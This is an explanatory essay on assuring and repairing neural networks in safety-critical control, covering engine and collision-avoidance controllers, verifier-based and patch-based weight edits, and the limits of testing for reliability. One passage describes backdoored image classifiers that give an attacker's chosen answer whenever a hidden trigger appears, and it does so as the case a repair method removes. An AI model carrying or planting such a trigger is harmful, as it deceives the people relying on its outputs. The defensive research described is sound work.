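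In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) apply SCANN to the control of an aircraft's gas turbine engine. They report that it can adapt as the engine degrades and is more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. The network's designers ran this demonstration themselves, using their own simulation tool and a model of an engine. The results make the idea plausible, but they are not evidence of how SCANN would perform in flight.

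In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe the constraints as barriers that permit an action only when certain preconditions hold. Engineers derive these constraints by hand before the engine enters service. One of the main hazards is surge, in which pulsations in the airflow can cause a loss of thrust or even destroy the engine. Engineers therefore specify a surge margin, a minimum distance between the engine's operating state and the point at which surge begins.

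### A limit that holds for every covered input

For one common type of fuzzy controller, it is easy to prove that a limit on the rules is also a limit on the output. Suppose rule i recommends the value vᵢ and fires with strength gᵢ, and the controller's output is the weighted average

y = (g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ).

Assume that no strength is negative, that at least one is above zero, and that every value lies between a and b. Since gᵢ is not negative, multiplying a ≤ vᵢ ≤ b by gᵢ gives

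a·gᵢ ≤ gᵢvᵢ ≤ b·gᵢ.

Let G be the sum of all the strengths. Adding these inequalities for all n rules gives

a·G ≤ g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ ≤ b·G.

G is above zero, so dividing by it gives a ≤ y ≤ b.

This proof covers weighted averages and applies to SCANN only if SCANN combines its rules that way. Where it applies, it is the strongest argument for asserting limits by hand. The limit holds on every input that makes at least one rule fire, tested or not, so the developers need neither a verifier nor a representative test set. Training can continue as long as it keeps the strengths non-negative and the developers reset any vᵢ that leaves the range. Retraining on counterexamples gives no such guarantee until a verifier has proved that the limit holds.

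All the assumptions are necessary. With strengths of 2 and −1 and values of 50 and 70, the average is (100 − 70)/1 = 30, which is below both values. If no rule fires, G is zero and the formula gives no answer. The controller needs another safe response for that case, or the developers have to prove that at least one rule fires for every input. For a related purpose, Kurd and Kelly suggest a "gating network" that would accept only data from a validated part of the input space.

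Developers also need to check a rule across its whole input range if its output is not constant. In a Takagi-Sugeno controller, a widely used fuzzy design, a rule's output can vary with the inputs. For instance, it might be 40 + 0.1(T − 700) for temperatures T between 700 and 900 °C. This gives 50 at 800 °C but 60 at 900 °C, so a developer who checked the rule only at the middle of its range would wrongly conclude that it stays within a limit of 50.

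Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that the output stays within a range. A valve allowed to open anywhere from 0% to 100% will always satisfy its limits, but it could still open fully when it should be shut.

### Limits that depend on the situation

Most safety constraints allow different outputs in different situations. The proof above doesn't cover these constraints, and checking each rule separately can give the wrong answer.

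Suppose fuel flow must not exceed 50 when the engine is hot but may reach 70 when it is warm. The analyst caps the "hot" rule at 50 and gives the "warm" rule a value of 70. Each rule looks acceptable. At some temperature that the engineers count as hot, the "hot" rule fires at 0.6 and the "warm" rule at 0.4, and the output is

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58.

The controller has exceeded the limit for a hot engine without breaking either rule. The weighted-average proof still holds, since 58 lies between 50 and 70, but it does not guarantee that the controller stays within the hot-engine limit.

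The analyst could repair this by hand in several ways, each with a drawback. She could cap both rules at 50, but a warm engine would lose 20 units of fuel flow that it could safely use. She could stop the rules from overlapping, but the output would jump from 70 to 50 as the engine crossed the boundary. Kurd and colleagues treat such jumps as a failure that a safety case has to rule out.

She could also lower the value of the "hot" rule. Suppose the limit applies from the temperature at which that rule fires at 0.6. A value of 36 is then low enough, because 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 70 = 49.6. As the temperature rises further, the "hot" rule gains strength and the output falls. Once it is the only rule firing, the engine gets 36 units, although 50 would be safe. If the limit also applied where the "hot" rule fires at only 0.1, its value would have to be −130, but a fuel flow can't be negative.

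The difficulty grows quickly with the number of inputs. A controller with five inputs and five fuzzy labels for each can have 5⁵ = 3,125 rules. If two neighbouring labels overlap on each input, as many as 32 rules can fire together, and the analyst must consider their combined effect. This may be partly why Kurd and colleagues concede that engineers cannot practically work out SCANN's bounds by hand for controllers with multiple inputs. The limitation is serious because many of the controllers that most need a safety case have several inputs.

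Several controllers may also act on the same engine. Kurd and colleagues discuss separate controllers for fuel flow, the exhaust nozzle and the vanes that direct air into the compressor. These controllers affect one another, so setting limits for each one separately can produce conflicting instructions.

### When the assertion is wrong

Limits that an expert sets correctly for normal conditions can also be wrong in an emergency. Kurd and colleagues give two sets of objectives for the same engine. In expected conditions, the surge margins are 6.6% and the turbine blade temperature is 813 °C. When the aircraft has to avoid a collision, the surge margin drops to 1% and the blade temperature rises to 1,730 °C, because damaging the engine is better than crashing. A controller that strictly enforced the normal limits could deny the pilot the thrust needed to escape.

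SCANN's bounds stay fixed while it learns, and Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected conditions can immediately make them invalid. They propose a system that would set new limits in flight, using a detailed model of the engine to predict the consequences. But the safety argument would then depend on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. Switching limits could also make the output spike suddenly, so they suggest adding functions to smooth the transition. They present this as a framework that still needs much work.

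Anyone who asserts rules by hand therefore has to decide how much training may change them. If training can change a rule, it can correct an expert's mistake, but it can also corrupt a rule that was right. Fixing the rule prevents both. KBANN gives more weight to the data, while SCANN gives more weight to the expert. Fixed rules are easier to defend for hazards that engineers understand well, such as exceeding the pressure a vessel can withstand, than for hazards where the right limit depends on circumstances that nobody has listed.

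Strict limits can reduce performance even when they are correct. Kurd and Kelly warned in 2003 that constraints might remove the flexibility that makes neural networks attractive, for example if developers allowed learning during development but not in service. The network would then be easier to analyse, but it could not adjust to a worn engine. Developers have to weigh that loss against the risk of certifying a network whose behaviour may change in ways they have not examined.

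### Limits on ordinary deep networks

The biggest obstacle to the York approach today is that most deep networks do not start from rules. For any given set of active nodes, a ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input, so in principle someone could rewrite the whole network as if-then rules, but there would be far too many to read. For the aircraft networks, each condition would also be an inequality in five sensor measurements rather than a familiar term such as "hot", so an expert would struggle to judge whether any one rule was wrong.

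It is still possible to limit the output without understanding how the network computes it. If z is the number a network would normally return, the developers can replace it with

y = a + (b − a)σ(z).

Since σ(z) always lies between 0 and 1, y stays between a and b for every input and every choice of parameters. Further training cannot break the limit unless it changes this last step. A monitor outside the network can also enforce the same range. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the term "safety bag" for an external monitor that keeps a system out of unsafe states.

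A built-in limit can also depend on the input. To enforce property 3 of the aircraft networks, for example, developers could add a step that checks whether the input is in the property's input set X. If it is, the step would raise the score for "clear of conflict" to at least 0.01 above the lowest of the other four scores, so that the system always chooses one of those four options. The complete system would then satisfy property 3 on every input in X, and its advice outside X would not change.

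This repair is exact and causes no drawdown outside X, but it has no repair generalisation. X ends at 1,800 feet. If the original network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" at 1,799 feet, it probably does so at 1,801 feet too, but the added step corrects only the nearer case. Inside X, the system falls back on the network's second choice, which may be a turn in the wrong direction. Property 3 permits any turn, so proving it would not reveal this error.

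The added step can also enforce a requirement where it shouldn't apply. "Clear of conflict" was probably reasonable advice for the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of their test of property 3. Adding the step to all 45 networks would satisfy the property everywhere but make those three worse.

Most importantly, the step does not remove the fault, because the parameters that produced the bad advice are unchanged and still affect every input outside X. To remove it, someone has to find new values for some of the network's roughly 13,000 parameters, and even an expert who knows exactly what the aircraft should do cannot work those values out by hand.

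## The case for calculating the parameter change

A solver can calculate new weights once a person has stated a constraint, for instance that the output must not exceed 1 on a certain input. This newer method resembles manual assertion, because a person still decides what must hold. It differs from what Kurd and Kelly meant by the term, since their analyst could read the corrected rule. After a computed edit, the analyst can read only the constraint, and the new weights are no easier to interpret than the old ones.

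### The smallest change to one output

The simplest case is the last layer of a network with a single output. Suppose the earlier layers turn some input into the features h = (1, 2). The last layer has weights w = (0.5, 0.5), so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The safety limit is 1, so the output has to fall by 0.5.

Many changes to the weights would achieve this. To find the smallest, split any change δ into a part that points along h and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes δ longer but has no effect on the output at h, so the shortest δ has none of it and points straight against h. If r is the amount by which the output must fall, then

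δ = −r · h / (h·h).

Here h·h = 1² + 2² = 5 and r = 0.5, which gives δ = (−0.1, −0.2). The new weights are (0.4, 0.3) and the new output is exactly 1.

The edit also affects other inputs. One with features (2, 0) used to give 1.0 and now gives 0.8. One with features (2, −1) gave 0.5 and still does. For any features h′, the output changes by

δ·h′ = −r · (h·h′) / (h·h),

so the side effect is proportional to h·h′, the overlap between the two sets of features. The overlap is 2 for (2, 0), which therefore gets two fifths of the correction, and zero for (2, −1).

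A ReLU layer could not produce the feature −1, because its outputs are never negative. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, no overlap can be negative, so this edit lowers the output on every input that shares an active node with the corrected one, whether or not that output was too high.

The answer also depends on how we measure the size of a change. The edit above is the smallest by ordinary (Euclidean) length. Most repair tools instead minimise the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) or the largest single change (the L∞ norm).

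| Size measured by | Change to weights | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (2, 0) | Output at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the edit) | none | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length | (−0.1, −0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| L1 norm | (0, −0.25) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| L∞ norm | (−0.17, −0.17) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All three edits meet the limit but otherwise differ. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for edits that changed a digit classifier's answer on one image. The L1 edit altered one of the 1,500 weights in the output layer, while the L∞ edit altered nearly all of them.

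### Where calculation and training part

A single step of ordinary training would have made the same change. If the loss is half the squared excess, ½(w·h − 1)², its gradient is (w·h − 1)h, or 0.5 × (1, 2). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so a step size of 0.2 changes them by (−0.1, −0.2), which is the Euclidean edit. Neither method therefore has an advantage when there is only one example and one layer.

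Calculating the change and training can give different results once the developer cares about more data. If she also wants the output at (2, 0) to stay at 1.0, a solver treats this as a second condition and returns the change (0, −0.25), which satisfies both. If she adds that the output at (2, −1) must stay at 0.5, the solver proves that no change to the two weights will work. Training on the same three demands would produce a compromise, and she could not tell whether a better run would have met them all. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, make this a main criticism of gradient descent. It can't show that no better solution exists, so developers keep trying new training settings in the hope that one works.

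Retraining and solving for the parameter change also differ when the network has more layers. Training usually adjusts every layer at once, so the features change and the overlap formula no longer gives the side effects. Solving becomes harder because the output is not a linear function of all the weights together. Most of the methods below work around this nonlinearity.

### Using a verifier to find weights

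A verifier normally searches for an input that makes a fixed network break the constraint, but Goldberger and colleagues fix the inputs and search for weights. Their example network has two hidden ReLU nodes and two outputs, one per label. On the input (3, 4), the hidden nodes compute ReLU(3 × 1 − 4 × 2) = 0 and ReLU(3 × 2 − 4 × 1) = 2. The outputs are −2 and 2, so the network assigns label 2, but the developer wants label 1.

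If every weight may change, the formula for the output multiplies one unknown by another, and general-purpose optimisers cope badly. So Goldberger and colleagues change one layer at a time. Let a and b be the changes to the two weights that feed the first hidden node. The node then computes

ReLU(3(1 + a) + 4(−2 + b)) = ReLU(3a + 4b − 5).

An ordinary node with inputs a and b, weights 3 and 4 and a bias of −5 would compute the same thing. A new network can therefore take the weight changes as its inputs, and an existing verifier can check whether any changes up to a given size make the original network choose label 1. Repeating the check with larger and smaller sizes narrows the search to the smallest change that works.

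With several faulty inputs, the new network needs a copy of the old one for each, and the verifier's work can grow exponentially. Editing only the output layer is much easier, because no ReLU stands between the changed weights and the output. With the L∞ norm the task becomes a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and fast solvers exist for that. (Goldberger and colleagues thought the L1 norm ruled this out, but Sotoudeh and Thakur handle it with a few extra variables.)

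In the example, the linear program changes two weights by 1 each, which makes both outputs exactly 0. This counts as a repair because the condition only required label 1 to score at least as high as label 2. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) prevents such ties by requiring a small gap between the scores.

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. To satisfy a whole property, Goldberger and colleagues run the same loop as counterexample-guided retraining, but replace the training step with a computed edit. If the loop ends, the result is the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the property. On one of the aircraft networks, they stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third edit. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) puts the practical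 limit of such verifier-based methods at a few hundred nodes.

Refaeli and Katz allow edits to more than one layer. Their tool cuts the network in two at a hidden layer, picks new values for that layer's neurons, and calculates the smallest one-layer edit on each side of the cut. It tries many values until time runs out and keeps the smallest result. It too guarantees correct outputs only for the listed inputs. In their toy network, the best one-layer edit has an L1 size of 2.21 and a two-layer edit has a size of 2.11. They prefer the two-layer edit because, they say, it affects the network's behaviour less.

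The example doesn't support that. On the faulty input, both edits change the two outputs by the same total, 22.1. The two-layer edit works partly by setting a weight of 0.01 to zero, and a later layer multiplies the result by 1,000. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the output, so making the smallest edit is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Separating activation from value

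A weight in a hidden layer is hard to solve for because it has two effects. It changes the value that a ReLU node passes on, and it changes which inputs turn the node on. Sotoudeh and Thakur use a network that, for x between 0 and 2, computes

−ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x rises to 1, then stays at −1. Doubling the weight on x in the second node gives ReLU(2x − 1), which is steeper but also turns on at x = 0.5 instead of 1. At a fixed x, the output plotted against the weight therefore bends wherever a node turns on or off, and a linear program cannot represent the bend.

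Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the nonlinearity that arises when a weight change switches nodes on or off by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which nodes are on. The value copy computes the output, but each of its nodes passes its value on only if the matching node in the activation copy is on. At first the copies are identical and together give the original output. The solver then edits one layer of the value copy. Since the activation copy never changes, each input turns on the same nodes as before, and the output at that input is a linear function of the edited weights, even when the layer is deep inside the network.

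Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. At present it is −0.5 and −1. If a and b are the changes to the weight on x in the first and second nodes, and the biases stay as they are, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a at x = 0.5, and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b at x = 1.5.

The smallest solution by the L1 norm is a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the linear program always either finds the smallest such edit to the chosen layer or shows that none exists. The result holds for listed points and almost any activation function. For a curved function such as the sigmoid, the value copy uses the tangent line at the input the function receives in the activation copy.

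The repair changes the network's output between the listed points in ways nobody requested. At x = 0.9 it lowers the output from −0.9 to −1.44, although neither condition allowed anything below −1. At x = 1 the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47, because the second node now turns on with a value well above zero. Fu and Li count this loss of continuity as a defect of the method. In an engine controller, it would bring back the sudden jumps that the York group wanted to avoid.

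When the points at which nodes turn on stay fixed, a repair can cover a whole region of inputs. Between those points the output of a ReLU network is a straight line, and a line stays within a range if both its ends do. For example, to show that the output lies between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, it is enough to check x = 0.5, x = 1.5, and x = 1 as approached from each side. Lowering the first node's weight on x from 1 to 0.8 gives −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.7 at x = 1.5, and −0.8 from both sides of x = 1. All four conditions are met, so the requirement holds for every x in the region.

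With more inputs, the straight lines become flat pieces, and the solver needs the corners of every piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of pieces to grow roughly as mⁿ for a region of n dimensions and a network of m nodes. The aircraft networks, with 300 ReLU nodes, would have roughly 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and over two trillion in all five dimensions. In practice, the method covers regions of one or two dimensions.

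To repair property 8 on an aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten flat slices through the five-dimensional input set. The repaired network provably satisfies the property at every point on those slices. But the slices have no volume in five dimensions, so an input drawn at random from the set will almost certainly lie on none of them. The property also permits either of two pieces of advice, and a linear program can't encode an either-or condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the faulty network already favoured, so the repair relies on that network's choice between them.

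The two-copy construction also doubles the number of parameters, and the result is no longer an ordinary network. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that changes the parameters but not the architecture. The tool accepts either a list of points or whole polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and its guarantee covers every point inside them. The developer describes each polytope by its corners. This is practical for a five-dimensional box, which has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴, so for images the regions have to be simple shapes such as the line between two pictures. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) extends the approach to a newer type of image classifier, with a guarantee that covers a listed set of images.

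### Patches beside the network

Fu and Li object that changing existing weights by any method can alter outputs arbitrarily far from the fault. They leave the weights alone and add a small patch network's output to that of the original network.

The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The output must stay between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both nodes are on at that point, and the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 throughout the region where they are both on. At the region's four corners, the output is 3 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 0), 1.5 at (0.5, 1) and 0 at (0.2, 0.4).

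A linear program looks for a linear patch p(x) that brings the output into range at all four corners, and hence everywhere between them, while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. The output at (1, 1) is 1 too high, so no patch can have a largest correction below 1. The patch p(x) = 0.25 − 1.25x₁ achieves that and gives 2, 1, 1.125 and 0. (The patch in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, repairs the corner at (1, 1) but takes the output at (0.2, 0.4) down to −0.3. The linear program that Fu and Li describe would reject it.)

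The patch must also disappear outside the region. Fu and Li build a support network g(x) that equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 once the input breaks any of the region's inequalities by 1/γ, where the developer chooses γ. They then add

ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

to the original output, with K at least as large as the patch ever gets. Inside the region g = 1, and the expression reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is just p. Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the original output stands.

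The guarantee therefore covers the whole linear region around each faulty input, including any faulty inputs not yet found. Fu and Li prove that the method always finds a patch. They also prove that, for a large enough γ, outputs in regions that don't touch the patched one stay exactly the same, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the constraint still do. But a large γ makes the output change sharply just outside the patched region. If γ is 1,000, a correction of 1 has to fall to zero by the time the input is 0.001 past the boundary. The output is still mathematically continuous, but the effect on an engine or an aircraft would be nearly the same as that of a jump.

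The method works only on ReLU networks, and how well it scales depends on how many regions need a patch. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) objects that with high-dimensional data a single property can span a very large number of regions. Even a simplified aircraft network with three inputs had 87 faulty regions for one property. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so patching all 87 regions would add about 5,700 parameters to a network that started with around 3,000.

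For large image classifiers, the number of inequalities per region also becomes a problem. In that case, Fu and Li attach the patch at a later hidden layer, which makes the linear program manageable. The proof of locality then applies to the features at that layer rather than to the images themselves, and two images that look nothing alike may have similar features.

### Solving for every input at once

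One can also give the whole repair task to a solver as a single problem. Cohen and Strichman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Their formula requires the new weights to produce an allowed output for every input in X. They let the solver change only a few weights, and they try to keep the network's decisions as close as possible to the original.

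This is harder than verification, because checking each candidate set of weights is itself a full verification problem. The formula also contains products of unknown weights and unknown inputs, and the standard algorithm for such formulas can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. But the guarantee covers the entire region, however many linear pieces it contains. Cohen and Strichman could handle ReLU networks with up to a few hundred parameters, far fewer than an aircraft network has.

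### Searching without a proof

Developers with much larger networks can give up the proof and search for better weights. There are far too many weights to try them all, so these methods first pick out the ones that seem to cause the fault. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) picks them using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the participants according to the average difference each one makes. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so the paper uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass through the network.

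The running example is a backdoor, which an attacker creates by training a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. The method computes each node's contribution to the answer in the infected network and in a clean version of it. It identifies the layers with the largest average difference as suspected sources of the backdoor, then picks out the nodes within them that have the largest individual differences. An evolution strategy then tries a batch of random changes to those nodes' weights, scores each one, and samples the next batch near the best. It also estimates which weights should change together.

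The score is a weighted sum of the remaining faulty behaviour, lost accuracy, shifts in the network's internal values and the size of the change. No term has to be linear or differentiable, so the method can work on properties such as fairness between groups, which are hard to write as inequalities on single outputs. But removing the fault is only one of the terms. In one backdoor setting, Sun and colleagues give the attack's success rate a weight of 5 and accuracy on clean images weights of 40 and 20.

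The result has only a measured score on sampled inputs, with no guarantee for regions or even for listed points. Sun and colleagues tested the method on VGG and ResNet image classifiers and on small networks for income and credit decisions. The backdoor example also assumes that the developer has a clean copy of the network, in which case the developer could usually just go back to that copy.

### Whether an edit treats only the symptom

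People who favour retraining can object that a solver forces the right output on the stated inputs but may leave in place whatever led the network to the wrong one. An edit to the last layer doesn't change the features, so if the earlier layers fail to distinguish two situations, they will still fail after the edit. On this view, a patch masks the fault rather than removing it, much like the output step that developers could add by hand.

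When a network confuses two situations, a solver can at least expose the problem. Suppose an approaching aircraft and a departing one produce identical features, and the output must be at most 1 for the approaching aircraft and at least 1.2 for the departing one. The linear program proves that no last-layer weights satisfy both conditions, so the developer knows that the fault lies earlier. A failed training run would not show this. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's test on the aircraft network, the linear program showed that only the last layer had a repair for all ten slices.

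The main reply, however, is that the side effects of a computed edit can be limited. Advocates of computed edits assume that the network is mostly right, in which case a careless repair may do more harm than the fault. For an edit to the last layer, engineers can calculate in advance the most that any output could move, even on inputs nobody has checked. The change (−0.1, −0.2) has a length of about 0.22, so it can't move any output by more than about 0.22 times the length of the input's feature vector. If that vector is never longer than 10, no output moves by more than about 2.24. This bound is too loose to help much when the safety limit is 1, but retraining the whole network gives no bound at all without further analysis. Fu and Li's theorem is much stronger. It guarantees that outputs away from the patch stay the same, so earlier tests and proofs there remain valid. The York analyst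 had a similar advantage when she rewrote a rule.

Advocates can also question whether the cause of a failure matters once there is a proof. If a network provably satisfies a constraint on all of X, no input in X can produce that failure, whatever the weights are. But the argument is weak when the proof covers only listed points, which is all that several of these methods guarantee. The network can still fail between those points, as the output of −1.44 between two repaired inputs shows.

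Advocates also reject the claim that an edit corrects only what the developer listed. Sotoudeh and Thakur want a repair to carry over to similar inputs, and in their tests it often did, generally with less drawdown than further training. But the overlap formula applies to correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and the edit lowered the output for the input with features (2, 0) by 0.2, although that output was already within the limit. Fu and Li avoid such changes by confining the patch to one region, which also means that it does nothing for a faulty input well beyond the region's boundary.

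## The case that removing known faults does not establish safety

Every repair described so far begins with a fault that someone has found. Sceptics agree that developers should remove such faults but deny that a network with no known faults is therefore safe. The constraints used in the repair may leave out something important, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. The tests that guided the repair also stop being independent evidence, because the developers changed the network until it passed them.

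These objections are older than neural network repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised similar ones about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that even if developers achieved the failure rates required of the most critical systems, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

### What a proof leaves out

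A verifier's proof covers one constraint on one input set. A network could satisfy all ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the aircraft networks and still steer the aircraft into an intruder's path in a situation the properties don't cover. It could also receive an input outside every set X, for example from a broken sensor. York's "partial-but-safe" network could fail in the same way if the developers missed a hazard.

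The proof can also mislead inside X. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the person or program that produced it may have made a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

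For many perception tasks, no one can write the constraint. The aircraft networks take five numbers as input, so a property can define X with a few inequalities. For "detect every pedestrian", X would have to be the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. No formula defines that set, and a program that could reliably identify those images would already be the pedestrian detector that the developers want to check.

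*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a list of images might miss. A detector trained in summer may encounter people in winter clothes, or a driving system may encounter an overturned truck. A network with no category for dogs can't give a correct answer when a dog crosses the road.

Verifiers of image classifiers usually check only whether the answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use a one-dimensional example to explain how such proofs could put an upper limit on the overall error. Suppose the inputs lie on a line of length 1 and are all equally likely. The network classifies 450 of them correctly, and a verifier proves that the network's answer doesn't change within 0.001 of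 each. If these intervals don't overlap, they cover 450 × 0.002 = 0.9 of the line, so the network is wrong on at most 10% of inputs.

This assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that the right answer is the same throughout each interval. Zhao and colleagues propose that an assessor state her doubts as a probability, such as 95% confidence that the error is at most 10%.

Covering a useful share of the inputs is much harder with images. A box that spans 90% of each pixel's range in a 784-pixel image contains only about one part in 10³⁶ of all possible images. Most possible images are meaningless noise, so this figure exaggerates the problem, but nobody has a formula that picks out the meaningful ones.

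### What a run without failures can show

Without a complete specification, developers can test the network on random cases like those it will meet in service. Let p be the probability that it fails on one such case, which safety engineers call a demand. If the demands are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the values of p that a run without failures makes implausible, set this probability to 5%:

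(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If p were larger, the network would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a device that rarely has to act. But at that rate, a controller that makes one decision a second would fail about once every 55 minutes.

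Littlewood and Strigini cite a much stricter requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. To support a claim that a system meets this requirement, using the same formula, developers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

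Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the developers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

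Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If she begins with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees the system run for t hours without failing, she should give it only a 50% chance of doing so for another t hours. She needs good reasons from some other source to be much more confident than that.

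This argument is weaker for neural networks, because computers can test them quickly. If a network makes one decision a second, one failure in a billion hours is a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per decision. The 3/n formula then requires about 11 trillion tests, which would take about four months at a million tests a second and would not require flying an aircraft.

But the developers also need to know the right answer to each test, and the tests must contain the same mix of inputs as the network will receive in service. The lookup table for the aircraft networks can supply the answers, but few other applications have one. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but warn that confidence now depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

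The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand frames of video from one drive show mostly the same road in the same weather, so they count as far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor has weak prior evidence and can't rule out such dependence, further successes can lower the confidence she can safely claim. The system may be succeeding repeatedly because the tests resemble one another, while its failure probability is still slightly too high.

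### Estimating the faults nobody has seen

Suppose developers run 10,000 random tests and find several faults, four of which caused a failure in exactly one test each. They then perfectly repair every fault they found. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, estimates that the repaired network will fail because of a fault nobody has seen yet in 4 of every 10,000 demands.

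If any one of the 10,000 tests had come last, it would have revealed a new fault only if none of the other 9,999 had revealed the same fault. This is true of four of the tests. The next demand is another random draw from the same source, so its chance of revealing a new fault should be about four in 10,000.

The algebra gives the same result. If fault i causes a failure with probability pᵢ on each demand, the chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all the faults gives the expected number that appear once. Dividing by n leaves

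Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the probability that a demand reveals a fault missed by n − 1 earlier tests.

The estimated probability of failure from unseen faults alone is 4 in 10,000. A developer who repaired every known fault, reran the same 10,000 tests and saw no failures might apply the 3/n formula and claim a failure probability below 3 in 10,000, which is lower than that estimate.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four faults. Treating the four as a random (Poisson) count gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 10 in 10,000. If no fault had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but even then unseen faults could exist. For example, a fault that affects one demand in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests.

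The method also assumes that the tests are independent and match operating conditions, that each failure comes from one identifiable fault, and that the repairs neither add faults nor remove unseen ones. Counterexamples from a falsifier don't meet the assumption about tests, because a falsifier searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

For a neural network, it is especially hard to say which failures share a fault. Suppose the four failures occurred on fairly similar inputs. One analyst might count four faults that each appeared once, which gives an estimate of 4 in 10,000, while another might count a single fault that appeared four times, which gives an estimate of zero. The second analyst would be right if a single repair corrected all four inputs and everything related to them. The sceptics' estimate therefore depends on how well a repair generalises, and advocates of retraining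 expect it to generalise well.

The number of faults also determines how much a repair achieves. Two networks might each fail on one demand in 10,000, the first because of a single fault and the second because of a thousand faults that each cause one failure in ten million demands. Either network would fail about once in 10,000 tests. Perfectly repairing the fault behind that failure would remove all of the risk from the first network but only a thousandth of the risk from the second.

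Conventional programs often have many faults that rarely cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix the fault behind each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

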